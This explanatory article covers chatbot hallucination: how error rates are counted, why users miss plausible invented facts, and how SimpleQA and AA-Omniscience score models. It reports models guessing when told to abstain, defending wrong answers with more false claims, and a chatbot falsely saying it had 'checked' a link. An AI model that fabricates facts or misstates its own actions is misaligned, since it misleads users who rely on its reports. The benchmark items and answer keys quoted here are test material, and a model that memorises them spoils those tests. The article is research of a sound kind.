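# Invented and unsupported facts in short chatbot answers: how often they occur and why users miss them

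## What counts as an invented claim, and how a rate is counted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Some of what they write is false and some has no support anywhere, and researchers usually call both "hallucination". Their estimates of how often it happens vary widely, partly because they test different models and questions and partly because they count different things.

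Here is a made-up answer to a question about the history of pedestrian crossings, with three of its claims marked:

> Britain's first pedestrian crossing signal went up in Bridge Street, Westminster, in December 1868 (true). Its inventor, the railway engineer John Peake Knight, sketched it on a train to Brighton (unsubstantiated). The gas that lit its lamps leaked and exploded in March 1870 (fabricated).

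The gas did explode and injure the policeman who worked the signal, but in January 1869. The answer's date, "March 1870", is a *fabricated claim*, meaning a specific statement of fact (a name, date, figure, quotation or source) that the model made up and that is false. Knight worked for railways and may well have sketched the signal on a train to Brighton, but the answer gives no source and the usual accounts of his life don't mention it. The sketching story is therefore an *unsubstantiated claim*, meaning one that nothing in the answer, its cited sources or the record supports, whether or not it is true.

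Real cases can be harder to classify. Shao (2025) opens *New sources of inaccuracy?* with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The claim is false, but a human satirist invented it and the model only repeated it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of answers drawn from supplied documents, ChatGPT described a possible US ban on TikTok as a response to Chinese policy. That interpretation might be defensible, but it is unsubstantiated because it doesn't appear in the document ChatGPT cited.

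Researchers disagree over the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", psychiatry's term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for truth. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms as misleading metaphors from the human mind. Changing the word would not settle the definition, because studies also define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for an error that comes and goes when the same question is repeated, while Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for an error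 that persists however the question is phrased. Kim, Gal and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. So a reply like "I'm not sure, perhaps March 1870" may count as a hallucination in one study and as an honest expression of uncertainty in another.

### Why a false date looks like a true one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program picks one, not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Pantsar and Fabry explain that ChatGPT can choose at random among the top candidates to vary its prose. This is one reason the same question can get different answers.

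No step in this procedure checks whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the text a model first learns from isn't labelled true or false. The model learns patterns from that text. Spelling follows patterns closely, so spelling mistakes are rare, but no pattern determines the date of a gas explosion in Westminster. The model has learned that a sentence of this type takes a month and a nineteenth-century year, and "March 1870" fits as well as "January 1869".

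In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that for each person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are plausible birthdays, but the real one is in autumn. An error can also be as short as one word. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with the mistakes marked, contains 2,419 erroneous passages, of which 197 are a single word.

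To explain why a model guesses when it could say that it doesn't know, we have to look at how models are trained and graded. Writing word by word does not by itself explain the errors, because people also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues note.

### Three things to count over

The answer about the crossing signal makes roughly seven claims that someone could check separately: where the first signal stood, when it went up, who invented it, Knight's profession, the sketch on the train, the gas explosion, and the explosion's date. One is false and another has no support. The error rate per claim is therefore 14%, or 29% if unsupported claims count as errors. The rate per answer, which counts an answer as bad if it has at least one bad claim, is 100%.

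*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports two hallucination rates for systems that retrieve passages of law and write an answer from them. The main rate counts claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, while the "strict" rate counts only contradictions. The strict rate needs some caution because it is higher than the main rate in several rows of the results. That can't happen if it counts a subset of the same errors, so the two rates probably come from different checking methods.

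An error rate can change a good deal depending on whether it includes unsupported claims. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sorts 85,022 claims into 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 that the available evidence could not settle. The error rate is 6.5% without the last group and 9.1% with it. Whether a claim counts as unsupported also depends on where the checker looks. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that compared a biography with one Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the method marked the claim as unsupported because the director's name appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

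The third denominator is *questions the model did not get right*. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A grading model puts each reply in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the exact value is uncertain counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of replies in each class, in that order, the two rates are:

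- error rate = *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- conditional hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The conditional rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. Jackson and colleagues call it the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 1. Its error rate is 9% and its conditional rate is 90%. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45, for an error rate of 15% and a conditional rate of 25%. The second model is much better at declining when it has no right answer to give, but someone who asked both models all 100 questions would still get more false answers from the second.

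### From claims to answers

A rate over claims and a rate over answers can describe the same behaviour, and simple probability connects them. Let each claim be wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. A claim is then right with probability 1 − *e*, all *n* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, and the answer contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

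| Wrong claims | 1 claim | 3 claims | 7 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 64.2% |

At an error rate of 2% per claim, a one-claim answer is wrong 2% of the time, and an answer as long as the one about the crossing signal contains at least one error about 13% of the time. The same system could therefore be reported as getting 2% of claims wrong or 13% of answers wrong.

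The formula makes a strong assumption that errors are independent. If errors always occurred together, so that an answer was either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 2% of the seven-claim answers would contain an error. If no answer had more than one error, 14% would. The true figure can therefore be well below the formula's 13% if errors cluster, but it can't be far above it.

We can check the formula against the legal study. One of the study's systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 7.5 claims per answer on questions about a civil code, and 1.2% of its claims were bad. The formula predicts errors in about 9% of answers, and Das and colleagues found them in 8.3%. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the formula predicts 70%, but they found 45.8%. Part of that gap comes from using averages. Even allowing for that, only 60 to 70 of the 168 answers would have had no bad claims if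 errors were independent. The actual number was 91, and 44 answers had two or more bad claims.

One reason for clustering is that a model can add false statements to support an earlier one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers with further false claims, most of which the same models marked as wrong when given them separately. The strength of this effect is unclear. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 small open models questions in bundles of five and found that accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three mistakes in a row. Zhao and colleagues, working with biographies by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring errors and almost none at greater distances.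 When they planted a false fact in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. The two results are compatible if runs of errors occur mostly because the topic is obscure. Half the bundles came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that has missed three facts about such a subject will probably miss the fourth even if the earlier mistakes have no effect on its answer.

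The formula also assumes that *e* is constant, but *e* tends to grow with length. In the GPT-4o biographies, 94.5% of facts had support at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well and moving on to ones it has learned less well. In the bundles of five, the models got the first fact right 51% of the time and the fifth 30%. Nearly all of them did better when asked the same questions one at a time. An error rate from one-fact questions therefore probably underestimates the error rate for claims in a long answer.

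### Why a short answer is a separate case

If a user asks only when the signal exploded, the whole reply may be "March 1870." That reply makes one claim, so the claim rate and the answer rate are the same. It has fewer claims that could be wrong than a longer answer, but its one claim is exactly what the user asked for. In the two-sentence version, the false date was an aside, and a user who wanted to know where the signal stood would have got the right answer.

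The longer version also gives a reader more to judge it by. If it had added that the signal worked for only a few weeks, the dates of December 1868 and March 1870 would have revealed the mistake. *HalluTruthQA-4K* has a category for answers that contradict themselves, which an answer with only one claim can't do. A bare date also gives the reader no source to open and no reasoning to check for gaps. Short answers tend to lose hedging as well. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been safer. Kim and colleagues argue that a confident wrong answer is the more dangerous kind because the reader gets no cue to check it.

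Extra text, such as reasoning and sources, gives a careful reader something to check, though it may also be fabricated. Someone who receives only "March 1870" probably knows nothing about Victorian traffic signals to compare it with, so they would have to look it up.

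## What users say they notice and what they miss

Most regular chatbot users have heard that answers can contain invented facts, and many say they have caught some. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their everyday experience with ChatGPT. They defined hallucinations as plausible but factually incorrect outputs. Of the 187 participants who had used a language model, 82% knew the concept, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

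The survey ran online from 6 December 2024 to 8 January 2025, so the answers concern models that are now about two years old. It had 4 multiple-choice questions and 11 open ones, all optional. One author sorted the open answers into categories and another checked the sorting. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email. They suggest the results hold for other people from similar cultural backgrounds, but volunteers for a university survey about ChatGPT probably know more about its errors than most users.

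The 18% who said no and the 14% who were unsure may have had similar experiences. One unsure participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", and many of those who answered "no" could have written the same. A few others apparently learned of the problem from the survey, which showed them an example. One of them, who hadn't found an error in any particular answer, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

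Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a much larger study, produced a much lower figure. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, and 29% described having seen AI's unreliability get in the way of good decisions. Another 8% expected it to. The gap between 68% and 29% probably comes largely from the questions. Ryser and colleagues asked directly whether people had observed hallucinations, while Anthropic counted those who brought up unreliability when talking about their hopes and worries. "Unreliability" is also a wider category than invented facts, and the sample consisted of people who liked Claude enough to keep using it.

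### Cues that work on bad answers

Ryser and colleagues also asked how people had recognised the hallucinations. Among those who reported experiencing them, 58% (about 74 people) named poor content as the main sign, and 5% (about 6 people) mentioned intuition or common sense. These cues can expose a bad answer but are little help with a reply such as "March 1870", the false date for the explosion of London's first crossing signal.

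"Poor content" included answers that one participant called "inconsistent or simply wrong". When an answer is only a date, it contains nothing else that could contradict the date, so only users who already know the right one will notice an error.

Users can rule out impossible claims with common sense, such as a date of March 1970 for a Victorian gas explosion, but they can't use it to work out whether the explosion happened in January 1869 or March 1870.

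Ryser and colleagues recommend relying on intuition, by which they mean fast judgement based on experience, to spot implausible output, especially when checking isn't feasible. This is reasonable advice, but intuition would not catch a plausible date like "March 1870". A reader's experience of history comes from the same kind of text as the model's patterns, so a date that the model makes up will usually feel right. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that quick judgements can also create unwarranted confidence.

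Users react more strongly to obvious nonsense than to a plausible wrong date. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Di Lodovico and co-authors (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that gave them meaningless replies. Experienced users took these for errors and novices thought the model was acting on its own, but the replies abruptly changed how participants saw the system.

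The errors people report may be the ones that are easiest to recognise. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, a survey of 220 people with 12 follow-up interviews, participants most often reported over-simplified and outdated information from ChatGPT. Users can often recognise an outdated answer because they have seen the news. Invented details may be rarer, or people may notice them less, and a survey of users can't show which.

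People mostly don't check answers at random, which limits how well checking can make up for weak cues. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One participant explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who follows this rule never checks the errors that seem right. Others chose what to check by importance and deliberately skipped simple facts and general knowledge, the questions most likely to get a one-line answer. The 38% may be too high, because some participants who said they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries.

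There is little evidence about very short answers. Neither Ryser and colleagues nor Anthropic separated experiences by answer length, so their results can't show whether people are less likely to notice an invented fact in a one-sentence answer than in a page-long one. People tend to leave simple facts unchecked, which suggests that they are, but this is an inference.

### Already knowing the answer

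Knowing the subject is the most reliable way to notice a plausible invention. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude's summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper contains no such result.

The real study describes poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol. Participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems to learn what people knew and thought about it. They did not measure memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. The summary also dated the paper to 2019, but it was published in 2018.

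None of the cues from the survey would have helped another reader. The summary was well written, and it is easy to believe that poetry helps memory, since people use rhymes to remember things. A precise figure looks like a measurement. Illingworth says that with somebody else's paper there would have been "no way of knowing from the summary alone". A reader who opened the paper would have found out. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, but nothing in the summary gave a reader a reason to do so.

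This is one person's account of one answer from a model that was the best available in April. Illingworth reports fewer outright inventions since then and says that invented references have "pretty much stopped". The usual problem now is that the summary exaggerates a real source's findings, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. That is harder to catch because the reader has to compare the summary with the source, not just check that the source exists.

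Other users have noticed that they rely on what they already know to catch errors. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* quotes a military worker in Mexico who took part in Anthropic's interviews. The worker noticed errors in familiar subjects and added, "I wouldn't know if the topic was alien to me, would I?"

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for 30 minutes on tasks from their own research. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about checking. One noticed that a summary had "GPT-4" where the paper had "GPT-4V", and said they caught the error because they had looked at the paper a little. They left it uncorrected because it didn't matter for the task. Another admitted accepting answers on an unfamiliar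 topic if they sounded plausible. Researchers who were new to a topic often did not verify anything.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, and academics probably check more than most users. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also point out that they could not see most quick decisions not to check. Participants talked through their work, but mentioned only the decisions they made consciously enough to report.

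Checking a chatbot's answer against an inaccurate source can also introduce an error. One participant in the same study followed a link to Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, which wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. The chatbot had called it a study, but the participant trusted the label over the chatbot and discarded the paper.

In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Illingworth could compare the summary with their own paper, but someone who has read a few articles about a subject may feel familiar with it without having anything so definite to check an answer against.

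### Fabrications that reached print

Professionals who write about AI have also missed invented quotations. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described two cases. The *New York Times* had found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, AI reporter Benj Edwards' employer had fired him for publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent.

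Axios doesn't explain how the quotations got into either text, so we can't tell whether the writers read them and believed them or never looked closely. Either way, knowing about hallucinations in general did not prevent the error. A made-up quotation is hard to catch for the same reason as Illingworth's 27%. It can fit the speaker and the subject perfectly, and the only way to show that it is false is to ask the speaker or check a record of what they said.

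*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes a case in which the municipality of Tromsø, Norway, commissioned a report to support closing eight schools. The report cited eleven sources that did not exist. Anyone who searched for them could have discovered this, but the report still came out. Its writers later admitted using ChatGPT.

These cases came to light because somebody eventually checked. They show that fabricated claims can get past professional writers, but not how often, because an unchecked false quotation looks like a real one.

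### What people do when they catch an error

Erdal looked at what users do next. The material came from WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Erdal searched it for users reporting trouble and for runs of apologies by the chatbot, and picked out 24 conversations in which a user kept returning to an error. Close analysis of six of them yielded four kinds of response:

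- contradicting the chatbot with what the user already knows;
- testing it with a question to which the user knows the answer;
- suggesting an explanation, such as that it hallucinated, and asking it to confirm;
- complaining directly.

The first two depend on the user's own knowledge. In the conversation that gave the thesis its title, the user wanted the Japanese support page for an Acer laptop, and the chatbot kept supplying wrong links. Unlike a wrong date, a bad link fails as soon as someone tries it, so the user didn't need prior knowledge to notice the error.

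The chatbot then apologised and wrote that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. This second fabrication was less obvious than the bad link because the user couldn't test it by clicking.

Erdal selected conversations in which the user had recognised an error, so the 24 cases can't show how often users miss one. Counting every complaint in a large collection of chats wouldn't show this either, because people rarely comment on answers. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 chats in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with models such as Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0. The person gave the chatbot no feedback in about 72% of the chats, and negative feedback in only about 3%.

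Wang and colleagues also asked participants to review the chatbot's replies after each conversation and flag hallucinations. This is a better way to collect errors than waiting for complaints, because it makes people look. In other chats, a language model played the user and outside annotators flagged the hallucinations. The flagging rate was higher in the human chats. Wang and colleagues write both that these chats contained more hallucinations and that humans were more likely to detect them. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because the flags record only the errors somebody recognised, and different people flagged each set.

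### What a survey can count

Every survey about noticed errors misses the errors that people believed. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asks how often in the past 30 days people have received chatbot responses "that were false or inaccurate". The options run from "never" to "very often" and do not include "I don't know". Someone who received 20 false answers and believed them all would sincerely tick "never".

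A figure like 68% is weak evidence of how many errors users miss. Suppose every user has received *N* false claims and notices each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The share of users who have noticed at least one is then 1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*. With 11 false claims each and a 10% chance of noticing, the share is 69%, and the average user has missed about 10 false claims. With 56 false claims each and a 2% chance, the share is 68%, and the average user has missed about 55. Both cases fit the survey by Ryser and colleagues about equally well.

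Real users differ in how much they ask and how much they know, which makes it even harder to infer error rates from what they report. If fewer people report errors next year, the models may be making fewer mistakes, or the remaining mistakes may be more convincing. Illingworth worries that people stop looking for mistakes when mistakes become rarer, which would also lower the number of reports.

We can't treat the number of errors users report as a minimum, because people sometimes reject true answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the correct replies propaganda. That user might well have said in a survey that the chatbot gave false information.

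Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale avoided some of these problems by checking answers themselves. They randomly sampled 50 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people in many countries and models released before 2025. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. The researchers treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source for it within 30 minutes.

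The twelve responses are more useful for showing what users overlooked than for estimating an error rate. They are far too few for that, and it requires the larger independent counts that other researchers have made. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures and invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user was given a choice of replies and picked the one with the most mistakes. By contrast, a user with expertise in Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

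These users said they cared about accuracy. In the accompanying survey of 1,500 people, 49% asked for truthfulness when describing how an AI should behave, more than asked for anything else. Some wanted the model to admit when it didn't know.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that users were "not always aware" of the mistakes, but they don't count the errors users missed. Such a count would be hard to get from chats alone, since a user who says nothing may have believed the answer, doubted it or stopped caring. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) shows how long a false belief can go unnoticed, even by someone keeping notes. One of its authors kept a journal of learning with a chatbot, accepted a wrong answer early on, carried the mistake through later entries and was distressed to discover it. A survey taken before that discovery would have recorded no error. To measure what people miss, researchers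 need to know which answers are false before anyone reads them and then ask each reader what they believe, as in controlled experiments.

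## Short factual questions answered without looking anything up

To count a chatbot's false answers, researchers need to know the right answers in advance. In a closed-book test, they ask a model questions that each have one short answer and compare its replies with an answer key. They switch off web search so that the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The two best-known tests of this kind are SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 and Google researchers later corrected, and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis still runs on new models.

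### SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks for the day a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explain how OpenAI collected the questions. An annotator wrote each one, along with its answer and a link to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed. Each question also had to have a single answer that would not change over time. For example, an annotator had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right if the question only asked where.

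A ChatGPT model then compares each reply with the answer key and gives it one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Weghorst | correct |
| Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals | correct |
| Virgil van Dijk | incorrect |
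| Van Dijk and Weghorst | incorrect |
| Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk, but not sure | incorrect |
| I don't know | not attempted |

The fifth reply names the right player and expresses doubt about the wrong one, but it still counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades.

The 2024 results are now out of date. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right, but it declined 35%, so it got far fewer wrong (36.1%).

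Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, answers with higher percentages were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, the percentage of times it gave the answer roughly matched the percentage of such answers that were right. A user who asks a question only once can't see how often the model would repeat its answer.

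SimpleQA's headline number is the F-score. It is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, it comes to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*)

A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an abstention adds 1, so wrong answers lower the score more, but not by much. Wei and colleagues warn that a model can raise its expected score by guessing whenever its confidence is at least 50%, but the actual threshold is lower. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above roughly half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would have slightly raised its expected score.

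### Correcting the answer key

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the test to 1,000 questions and fixed several faults. Many of the original questions were near-copies of each other. For example, 119 asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, 8 asked for the code of an Indian transport office, and 7 asked for the episode of *South Park* in which something happens. A model that knew little about Colombian towns would have lost points on 2.7% of the test. Too many of the answers were also dates, and too many of the questions were about science and technology.

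The answer key had mistakes too. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% were faulty. One question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015. After narrowing the set to 1,218 questions, Haas and colleagues checked for sources that contradicted each other and removed 145 questions, or 12%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but there is also reason to expect the second to be higher. At most of the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred to keep questions that leading models got wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the key itself is wrong.

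They also graded numbers less strictly. The key gives 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 incorrect. The new key accepts anything within 5%. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect.

When Haas and colleagues removed the conflicting questions and added ranges for the numbers, the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. About four points of the model's apparent errors were therefore faults in the test. The researchers then discarded 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, to leave room for future models to improve, and the score fell to 55.6%. The error rate on a test like this depends partly on how hard its makers decide to make it.

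Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result of the 13 models tested, answering 55.3% of the questions correctly and 43.6% wrongly. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked lower, with almost the same F-score (28.3% and 28.2%). But Opus 4 declined most of the questions and answered 16% of all questions wrongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% wrong. Comparing the two by F-score alone would miss this fourfold difference in false answers.

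### A test that penalises guessing

AA-Omniscience separates these two kinds of model more clearly. Jackson and colleagues used a GPT-5-based program to generate its original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The program also rewrote or removed unclear questions. For example, one draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

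Another question asks which county the farm was in in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case about a 79-acre farm. The answer is Faulkner County. "Polk County" counts as incorrect, but this fabrication is hard to notice because Polk is a real county in Arkansas and very few readers would have any reason to doubt it.

Under the instructions, the model should reply with only the answer and no explanation. If it doesn't know, it should make that clear, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The test therefore measures bare replies that give a reader nothing to check, and a model that guesses does so despite being asked not to. Most chatbot users never make that request, so models may well guess more often in ordinary use on equally hard questions.

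At launch, the grading model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. Its instructions are strict about version numbers. If the answer key gives 1.5.0, the reply "1.5" is incorrect, although few people would call it a hallucination. The instructions are more lenient about admissions of ignorance. One reply was that the model did not know who had proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted.

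Alongside the conditional hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), Jackson and colleagues report an index that counts right answers against wrong ones:

index = 100(*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

As before, *c* is the number of correct replies, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstained.

The index, now called the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. If a model has probability *q* of being right, a guess adds *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above 50%. Guesses with a one-in-five chance of being right could help a model on SimpleQA, but on average they lower its score here.

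A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch, an oddity that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

### From the conditional rate to the number of wrong answers

To turn a conditional rate into an error rate over all questions, multiply it by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

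error rate = conditional rate × (1 − accuracy)

In the launch results from November 2025, GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 39 right and gave a wrong answer to about 49, which is 81% of the remaining 61. Its index was therefore about −10 (39 minus 49).

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 16 of every 100 questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 22 of the other 84, a conditional rate of 26%. It answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

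A reader who already has an answer needs a different figure, the share of given answers that are wrong, which is *i* / (*c* + *i*), leaving out partial answers. This was 49 out of 88 (56%) for GPT-5 and 22 out of 38 (58%) for Haiku. Haiku declined much more often, but when it did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5. A model with a low conditional rate can therefore still give unreliable answers.

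Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. The model with the best index at launch also varied by field: Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health.

### Standings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, which could have ended up in models' training data. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version because of these changes, not because they have become worse. The grading model has also changed twice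 since launch, most recently in August 2026, so even scores from the old version are not perfectly comparable with each other.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67) on the live board of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the 21% of questions it did not get right, it therefore answered about 57% wrongly, which is its conditional rate. Because the board rounds its figures, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

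Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest conditional rate, 4%. The board's summary doesn't give their accuracy, but the three best net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. With a conditional rate of 4%, their accuracy can be at most about 66%. The Gemini models failed to give a fully correct answer to at least a third of the questions, but almost always because they declined or gave a partial answer. Between 1% and 4% of all their answers were wrong.

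The table shows these results next to some older ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Conditional rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
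| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | at most 66% | 4% | 1–4% | not known |

Which of the two current models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Argon, but also at least 8 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable, while Gemini would be safer for anyone who doesn't check.

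Gemini has both the lower conditional rate and the lower error rate in this pair, but the two measures don't always rank models the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher conditional rate than Claude Opus 4.1, 73% against 48%, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall, 24% against 31%, because it answered many more questions correctly and had far fewer left to guess at. A ranking by "hallucination rate" would put Opus 4.1 ahead, even though it gave over 400 more false answers across the 6,000 questions.

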